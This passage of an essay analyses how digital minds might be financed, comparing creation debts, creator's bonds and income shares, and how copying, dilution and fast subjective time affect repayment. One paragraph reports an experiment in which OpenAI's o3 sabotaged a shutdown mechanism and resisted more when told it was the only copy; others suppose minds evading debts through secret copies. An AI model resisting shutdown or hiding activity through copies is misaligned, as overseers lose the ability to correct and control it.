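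Digital minds might eventually vote too, and a legislature that represented them could approve a general levy. But copying makes it hard to give them equal votes. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Elsewhere they discuss making anyone who creates duplicates share their voting power with the copies. That might be sensible for elections, but minds with a fraction of a vote each would have less say over any levy they had to pay.

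Taxes also apply generally, so two neighbors with the same income and circumstances owe roughly the same amount, whoever their parents were. A creation debt would fall only on digital minds and could vary by maker, so two minds doing the same work for the same pay might owe very different shares. A government that taxed people more for having been conceived in a laboratory would face an obvious complaint of discrimination. Bostrom (2001) states the principle behind that complaint in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came to exist.

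Finally, investors who hold government debt can collect only from the government, not from any particular taxpayer. A bondholder cannot demand $110,000 from a newborn, and the child will owe nothing toward the debt in a year when it earns and spends nothing. A creation debt, by contrast, would give one company a claim on one mind. The comparison with taxes therefore supports a public levy on digital minds, of the kind described earlier, much better than it supports a debt to their makers.

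A maker might also say that the mind has nothing to complain about because it would not exist without the debt. The standard objection is that this would excuse far too much, since a couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery could say the same if the child's life was barely worth living.

### The creator's bond

A law could instead require the maker to put up money for the mind. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Some people would make far more children than they could support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom expect that society would limit reproduction, perhaps with a quota of permits or a bond that prospective parents must post, large enough to meet their children's needs. They think similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, which could reproduce that quickly.

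Bostrom's earlier principles give a moral basis for the bond. One is that creators have a responsibility to "make fair provisions for their progeny". Another is that creators who control what sort of being they create are jointly responsible for what it does. On this view, a maker who chose a mind's abilities and values would bear some responsibility if the mind failed to support itself.

Shulman and Bostrom mention the bond in one sentence without working out the terms, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a mind costs $30,000 to create and $30,000 a year to run, and the law requires a bond covering two years of running costs. The maker then needs $90,000 at the start instead of $30,000. If the mind supports itself, the maker gets the $60,000 back after two years. If the maker could have earned 5% a year on that money elsewhere, the bond would have cost it about $6,150. If the mind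 earns only $20,000 a year, the bond covers the shortfall and the maker loses another $20,000 over the two years.

A fixed creation debt would have made the mind's shortfall worse. The bond puts the loss on the maker, who decided to create the mind. It would also discourage makers from creating minds that were unlikely to earn a living. But some minds with uncertain prospects, who might have been glad to exist, would never be created.

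Two years of cover may not be enough. Children need support for about eighteen years, while a digital mind might be able to work from its first day but lose its job to a newer model in its third year. *The Endless Umbilical Cord* argues that parents expose their children to lifelong risks and have lifelong obligations to them, though a grown child's independence can limit what the parents must do. Few makers could post a bond for a life with no natural end. Makers could instead insure one another through a pool, each paying a premium for every mind it created.

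The bond would also need to hold its value. If it were $60,000 in cash and the price of computing power doubled, it would keep the mind running for only one year. A bond that promised a fixed amount of computing time, held by a company other than the maker, would avoid this. The law would also have to stop the maker from adding the cost of the bond to what the mind owed, or the mind would pay for its own protection.

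## What copying does to an income share

A bond adds to the cost of making a mind, and a right to refuse the debt makes repayment less certain. A maker that accepted both would need another reason to go ahead, which would be hard to find if the mind also owned everything it earned.

### Paying for a mind that keeps its earnings

Bostrom and Shulman see no conflict between sharing the benefits of AI fairly and letting developers and investors earn sizable private returns. But they describe a threat to those returns that funders of students do not face. The files that define a digital mind are also the valuable product its maker paid to develop, so each instance carries its maker's intellectual property. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict an instance's ability to sell that property, because otherwise it might not be profitable for companies to train better AI systems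 or deploy them widely.

Suppose a maker spends $100 million on developing a mind and plans to recover $10,000 from the earnings of each of 10,000 copies. One copy sells its own files to a rival for $1 million. The rival can then run as many copies as it likes and, with only $1 million to recover, charge less for their work. The maker's copies lose their customers, so the maker loses its share of their earnings.

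Friedman's investors didn't need a rule about copying, because a doctor can sell her time but not a copy of her training. An engineer who changes jobs is a closer comparison, since she can take her skills to a competitor but not her old employer's trade secrets. A digital mind's skills and the trade secrets it has learned are stored in the same files, so copying the skills also copies the secrets.

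The restriction could easily become a control right. A mind that is only barred from selling copies of itself can still move to another company's computers and work for whomever it likes. But if the restriction also leaves the maker free to copy the mind at will, the maker has kept much of what an owner has. A fairer rule would allow a new copy only when both the maker and the mind agreed.

Most advocates of economic rights for AI have goals other than a return for the maker. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs with goals of their own would have less reason to deceive people if they could own themselves, hold property and make contracts. His example, in a reply to a critic, is an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make paperclips. If it can earn money and buy paperclips legally, theft and fraud are not worth the risk, since it could be deactivated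 if caught.

Barnett says people would lose little by letting AIs own their labor if the AIs already shared human goals, because such AIs could donate their income to humans. His post does not discuss how developers would recover their costs. An investor could not rely on these donations, because they might go to anyone and an investor needs to know in advance how much money will come back.

The post *AI welfare vs. AI rights* starts from the AI's own interests and compares future AIs to adult humans, for whom the most important rights may be to choose their work, earn an income and own property. *Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give an AI legal ownership of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and of the computing power it needs to exist. These rights would be as unalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity, so a funder could never seize the mind as security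 for a debt. If "unalienable" also means the mind cannot sell its weights, the rule would do part of what Bostrom and Shulman want. But neither right gives the developer a return, and somebody still has to pay for the mind's computing power.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run, which would give investors a more familiar kind of equity. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The law would recognize an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so that people could tell which AI did what. A maker could own an A-corp and take its profits, but this would be a stake in a business rather than a share of a mind's pay, and it would have no cap or end date.

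Among these proposals, only the Windfall Trust post mentions an income share, and it leaves the terms open.

The same post gives a reason to doubt that makers would choose an income share if they could own the minds they create instead. It mainly argues that free workers try harder, invent more and move to the jobs where they are most useful, and cites research on Russia, where abolishing serfdom raised industrial output by between 39% and 86%. But it acknowledges that unfree labor was often immensely profitable for those who controlled it, even though it made everyone else poorer. Income shares would therefore probably arise only if the law first ended ownership and then offered makers a share as compensation.

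The mind might also have a claim that offsets the maker's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that some early AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that people placed on them for public safety, or for great benefits they brought to others. A court that enforced a creation debt would then have to subtract whatever people owed the mind.

### A share that takes the whole surplus

Suppose, for illustration, that a mind costs $100 to create and $90 a month to run, and that it earns $100 a month. Leaving out interest for now, it has a surplus of $10 a month.

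If the maker takes 10% of everything the mind earns, the mind pays $10 a month, which is its whole surplus, and repays the cost of making it in ten months. If competition from copies pushes the mind's pay down to $95, it owes $9.50 a month but has a surplus of only $5. It cannot keep running unless someone lends it the other $4.50 each month.

If the maker instead takes 10% of what the mind earns above its running costs, the mind pays $1 a month at the higher wage and 50 cents at the lower one. The payments never leave it unable to cover its running costs, but repayment takes 100 months at the higher wage and 200 months, or more than 16 years, at the lower one.

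The table adds a third contract, which takes half the surplus, and a third wage, in case copying pushes pay down further.

| Monthly pay | 10% of all earnings | 10% of the surplus | 50% of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | repaid in 10 months; mind keeps $0 a month | repaid in 100 months; mind keeps $9 | repaid in 20 months; mind keeps $5 |
| $95 | mind is $4.50 a month short | repaid in 200 months; mind keeps $4.50 | repaid in 40 months; mind keeps $2.50 |
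| $91 | mind is $8.10 a month short | repaid in 1,000 months; mind keeps $0.90 | repaid in 200 months; mind keeps $0.50 |

The contract that protects the mind best is unlikely to attract a funder. If the funder wants a return of 1% a month, the interest on $100 is $1 a month. Under the second contract, a mind with a wage of $100 pays only that $1, so the debt never shrinks. At a wage of $95 the debt would grow, unless the contract had a fixed cap, in which case the funder would earn less than it wanted.

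Taking half the surplus comes closer to suiting both sides. At 1% monthly interest, the mind would repay its debt in about 22 months at the higher wage and about 51 months at $95. At $91 the payment would be 50 cents a month, too little to cover the interest.

The first contract also weakens the case for giving AIs economic rights. According to the Windfall Trust post, workers who cannot keep the fruits of their labor do as little as they can. A mind that hands over its whole surplus is in much the same position, though only for ten months if its pay holds up. Salib and Goldstein want economic rights to reduce the risk of conflict between humans and AIs by letting both sides gain from trade, but a mind that gains nothing from its work has less to lose from a conflict.

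The maker cannot, under any contract, collect more than the surplus and leave the mind able to run, so the maker's return depends mainly on how far copying reduces that surplus.

### How far pay could fall

In Hanson's example of the uploaded lawyer, the people willing to work for the least set everyone's wage. Refusing to be copied would not protect other lawyers' pay, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person. Many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same pressure on digital minds in general. If companies keep building minds and hardware until a mind's wages barely cover its costs, wages could fall toward "machine subsistence levels", which might be too low for humans or older digital minds to live on.

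In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tries to reassure readers about near-subsistence wages by pointing out that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. A critical review of the book at Econlib (2016) cites the passage as an example of reassurance that backfires. The history doesn't help an investor, because someone who lives at subsistence has no income left to share.

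Each decision to copy can be reasonable even if the result is bad for the minds involved. Hal's mailing list post *Re: Upload Economics* describes uploads that each make a copy or two, perhaps because a third party pays them to. The uploads all end up worse off, while people who are not uploads can benefit if society distributes the gains well. A funder of creation debts would be such a third party, paying for copies that make earlier debts harder to repay.

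Funders would also limit copying, because they would not knowingly pay $100 for a mind that could never repay it. Suppose a mind can expect to work for 50 months before a newer model replaces it. Ignoring interest, it would need a surplus of $2 a month to repay $100 in that time, so funders would stop creating minds when pay fell to about $92 a month. At that pay, the funder would need all of the surplus, and the mind would keep nothing for itself during its working life.

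This limit is much weaker if the first mind is expensive and its copies are cheap. Suppose the $100 paid for development, and each new copy costs only $5 for hardware. A surplus of 10 cents a month repays $5 in 50 months, so copying could continue until pay fell to $90.10. At that wage the first mind would need 1,000 months to repay its $100, even if it handed over its entire surplus.

The maker could spread the development cost over all the copies. With 100 copies, each would owe $1 for development and $5 for hardware, and could repay the $6 in 50 months on pay of $90.12 a month. A rival that bought or stole the files would have to pay only for the hardware, and could sell the same work for $90.10. That two-cent difference is enough to take the maker's customers, which is why the restriction on selling intellectual property matters so much.

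Hanson expects the market for trained uploads to work much like the market for software, where a company charges well above the cost of making another copy to recover its initial investment. To keep the price up, a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could make more on its own. That would protect both the minds' wages and the maker's return, but customers would pay more, and competition authorities usually object when sellers agree to limit supply.

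Pay would probably not fall immediately. Hanson points out that labor markets take time to absorb new workers, that people learn most jobs partly by working alongside others, and that abilities vary. A large family of copies may also do creative work badly because its members think alike. The delay gives the maker and the mind a reason to prefer quick repayment. In the example, if pay stayed at $100 for 20 months and then began to fall, a mind that paid half its surplus would clear the debt in that time, while one that paid a tenth would still owe $80.

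### Which copy owes the money

An income share is a claim on one person's pay, and a human graduate remains one person. If a digital mind that owes $100 copies itself, the contract has to specify what the copy owes.

If each copy owes the full $100 that the mind cost to develop, ten copies would repay $1,000, and the maker would profit from making more of them whether or not their lives went well. If the copy owes nothing, a mind that regards its copy's survival as its own could escape its debt by copying itself, passing its work to the copy and shutting down.

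Arbel and colleagues describe a similar problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are equally happy whichever of them gets what she wants. If a court orders Anna to pay compensation, she can give everything she owns to Betty first, so punishing only one twin would achieve little. If the twins did not care about each other, it would be pointless and unfair to punish Anna for what Betty did. A court would therefore need to know whether the twins cared about each other.

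Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that a shutdown would end the only copy of them, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some current models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The evidence is thin, because a model may respond to the wording of a prompt without caring about anything, but it is still a reason not to design a contract on the assumption that every copy looks after only itself.

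The best solution may be a single debt for the whole family, which ends when the copies together have paid it once. Yale's students resented a group debt because the most successful paid for the least successful. Copies in similar jobs would earn much the same, so each would pay roughly its own part, at least until their lives diverged. An A-corp could hold the family together legally, owing the debt itself and paying it from the copies' earnings. Its human owners would then have to give up any claim to profits beyond the agreed share, or the copies would be worse off than under the creation debt.

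A single debt would not remove the temptation to hide income. One critic of Barnett's post argued that an AI that wants something will look for ways around any rule that stands in its way. Barnett replied that good rules can make cooperation the better choice for most AIs. If he is right, the size of the share matters, because a mind that keeps 90% of its surplus has much less reason to risk its legal rights by passing work to a secret copy than a mind that keeps nothing.

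### When every copy loses its income at once

The pool of three graduates made money because one of them earned much more than the others. Identical copies in identical jobs earn about the same, so either nearly all of them repay or nearly none do, and a pool of their debts has no high earner to make up for the losses.

Suppose a funder backs 100 graduates, each with a one-in-five chance of losing their job next year for reasons unrelated to the others. About 20 will lose their jobs, and the number will very rarely exceed 30. Suppose instead that the funder backs 100 copies of one mind, and there is a one-in-five chance that a better model will take all their customers. The average loss is the same, but either all the copies lose their income or none do, however many the funder backs.

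Such losses are likely because software companies routinely replace old versions with new ones. Shulman and Bostrom expect that a company could delete a digital mind and immediately run a copy of the newest version on the same hardware. A family of copies might lose its market in a week, whereas a human profession can take decades to decline.

Crime could have the same effect. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a set of copies may earn its living from the intellectual property it embodies, which a single act of piracy could make worthless. An attacker could also experiment on one stolen copy to find a psychological weakness, then exploit it in all the others. A scandal involving one copy could damage every copy's reputation, much as a fault in one car can lead to the recall of the whole model.

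A funder could reduce the danger by holding claims on many kinds of minds, made by different companies and doing different work. But all of them would buy computing power from the same few suppliers. Recessions can hurt many graduates at once, but graduates don't share this dependence. If the price of computing power rose so that the mind in the example cost $96 a month to run instead of $90, its surplus would fall by 60%, and so would the surplus of every other mind with the same income and costs.

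An income share would still protect each mind from owing money in a month when it had no surplus. The funder would want a higher return for carrying a risk it could not spread, and the minds would pay for that in good months. A public pool could accept a lower return, but after a bad year it would need money from taxpayers.

### Copies that dilute an investor's share

A funder of digital minds could lose money even if its percentage stayed the same, because new copies would reduce the pay that the percentage applied to. In share dilution, by contrast, a company issues new shares and each old share becomes a claim on a smaller part of the business.

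Suppose a maker has created ten copies that each earn $100 a month and have a surplus of $10. It sells an investor the right to 10% of each copy's surplus, which brings in $10 a month in total. The maker then creates ten more copies at $5 each and keeps the same 10% claim on them. With twice as many workers, each copy's pay falls to $95 and its surplus to $5. The investor now receives $5 a month. The maker also receives $5 a month, from the new copies, and recovers their $50 cost in ten months. Each of the first ten copies now keeps $4.50 a month instead of $9.

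If the maker had kept all the income shares, the ten extra copies would have been a waste of money, because twenty copies paying 50 cents each bring in the same $10 a month as ten copies paying $1. A maker therefore has a good reason to limit copying while it holds the income shares, and loses that reason when it sells them. BloomTech had a similar problem after it sold its students' contracts, though it could not copy its graduates.

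A mind could also dilute the maker's share by copying itself. Bostrom and Shulman think freedom of reproduction will need to be adapted for AIs, whose ability to reproduce far exceeds that of humans. A ban on copying without the maker's permission would protect the maker but give a private company power over whether someone could reproduce. A public limit on the number of copies, or a requirement to post a bond for each new one, would restrain both the mind and the maker without leaving the decision to the maker.

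### Time as the mind experiences it

Income share agreements for graduates set their terms in calendar years. A ten-year term would feel like millennia to Hanson's fast upload. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, and they argue that experienced time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life.

Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by Hanson that doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. Suppose the mind in the example runs ten times as fast, and its costs and earnings both rise tenfold. It now earns $1,000 a month and costs $900 to run, which leaves a surplus of $100. If it owes 10% of that surplus, it repays its $100 debt in ten calendar months, which it experiences as 100 months. A mind at normal speed would also experience 100 months of payments, so speed does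 not change the burden as long as payments stop once the debt is repaid.

Without a cap, the amount a mind pays depends heavily on its speed. Over a ten-year contract, the mind at normal speed would pay $120, and the fast mind would pay $1,200 over what felt like a century. A slow mind would benefit from the same contract. At a tenth of normal speed, it would have a surplus of $1 a month and pay $12 in ten years, which would feel to it like one year. A maker might respond by insisting on a minimum speed, which would give the maker control over how the mind lived.

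Hanson notes that interest rates, by contrast, would seem lower to a fast upload. A debt that grows by 12% in a calendar year grows by only about 1% in each year that a mind running at ten times human speed experiences. But he expects market interest rates to rise if fast minds can increase their wealth as quickly as they think, in which case most of this advantage would disappear.

Court delays would become much harder to bear. A human who disputes a debt may wait a year for a hearing, which Hanson's upload would experience as 260 years. If it had to keep paying in the meantime, it might repay the money many times over before a judge looked at the contract.

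### What better terms could and could not solve

The contract can reasonably address several of these problems. The terms in the table are inferences from the examples above and from human income share agreements.

| Problem | Term that would help | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls toward the running cost | Take a share only of earnings above running costs, at the market price of computing power | The funder waits longer and may never recover its money |
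| Each copy owes the full development cost | Set one payment cap for the whole family of copies | Somebody has to keep track of every copy |
| New copies reduce an investor's income | Require the maker to keep part of every claim it sells, and to share payments from new copies with earlier investors | The maker raises less money at the start |
| All copies lose their income together | Hold claims on different kinds of minds, and keep a reserve | Returns are lower in good years |
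| A fast mind pays for centuries | End payments at a cap, or after a set amount of experienced time | A mind could run slowly to delay payment |
| A court takes a year to decide | Suspend payments during a dispute | Some minds may bring disputes to delay payment |

The cap is the most important term in the table because it limits how much the maker can profit from speed or the number of copies. It also makes the contract more like an income-contingent loan, since the maker gives up the large gains that an equity investor hopes for. The maker needs those gains less than Friedman's investors did, because identical copies do not include a few high earners who could pay for the rest.

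The restriction on selling intellectual property would also have to be in the law, not just the contract. A maker can sue a copy for breaking a promise not to sell its files, but not the buyer, who made no such promise. Suing the copy wouldn't recover much either, because a new mind has little money and the maker could hardly ask the court to hand over the mind.

If competition pushes pay down to just above the cost of computing power, no contract term can restore the surplus. A fair share of it is close to nothing, and a larger share only makes the mind poorer. A funder could then recover its costs only by limiting how many minds exist, which depends on what every other maker does. Two makers can both do well if they both limit copying, but either can gain customers by making more copies, and a contract with one mind does not bind that mind's competitors.

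Some of those competitors would probably be AI systems owned by companies, not free minds. An owned system has no right to a surplus, and its owner may be willing to sell its work for a few cents more than the system costs to run. A free mind with a creation debt has to charge enough for the same work to pay its maker and still have something left. Customers could save money by hiring the owned system, and the maker could earn more by owning minds than by lending to them. Only a law covering both kinds of mind could remove that advantage, and a company could still run owned minds in a country without such a law.
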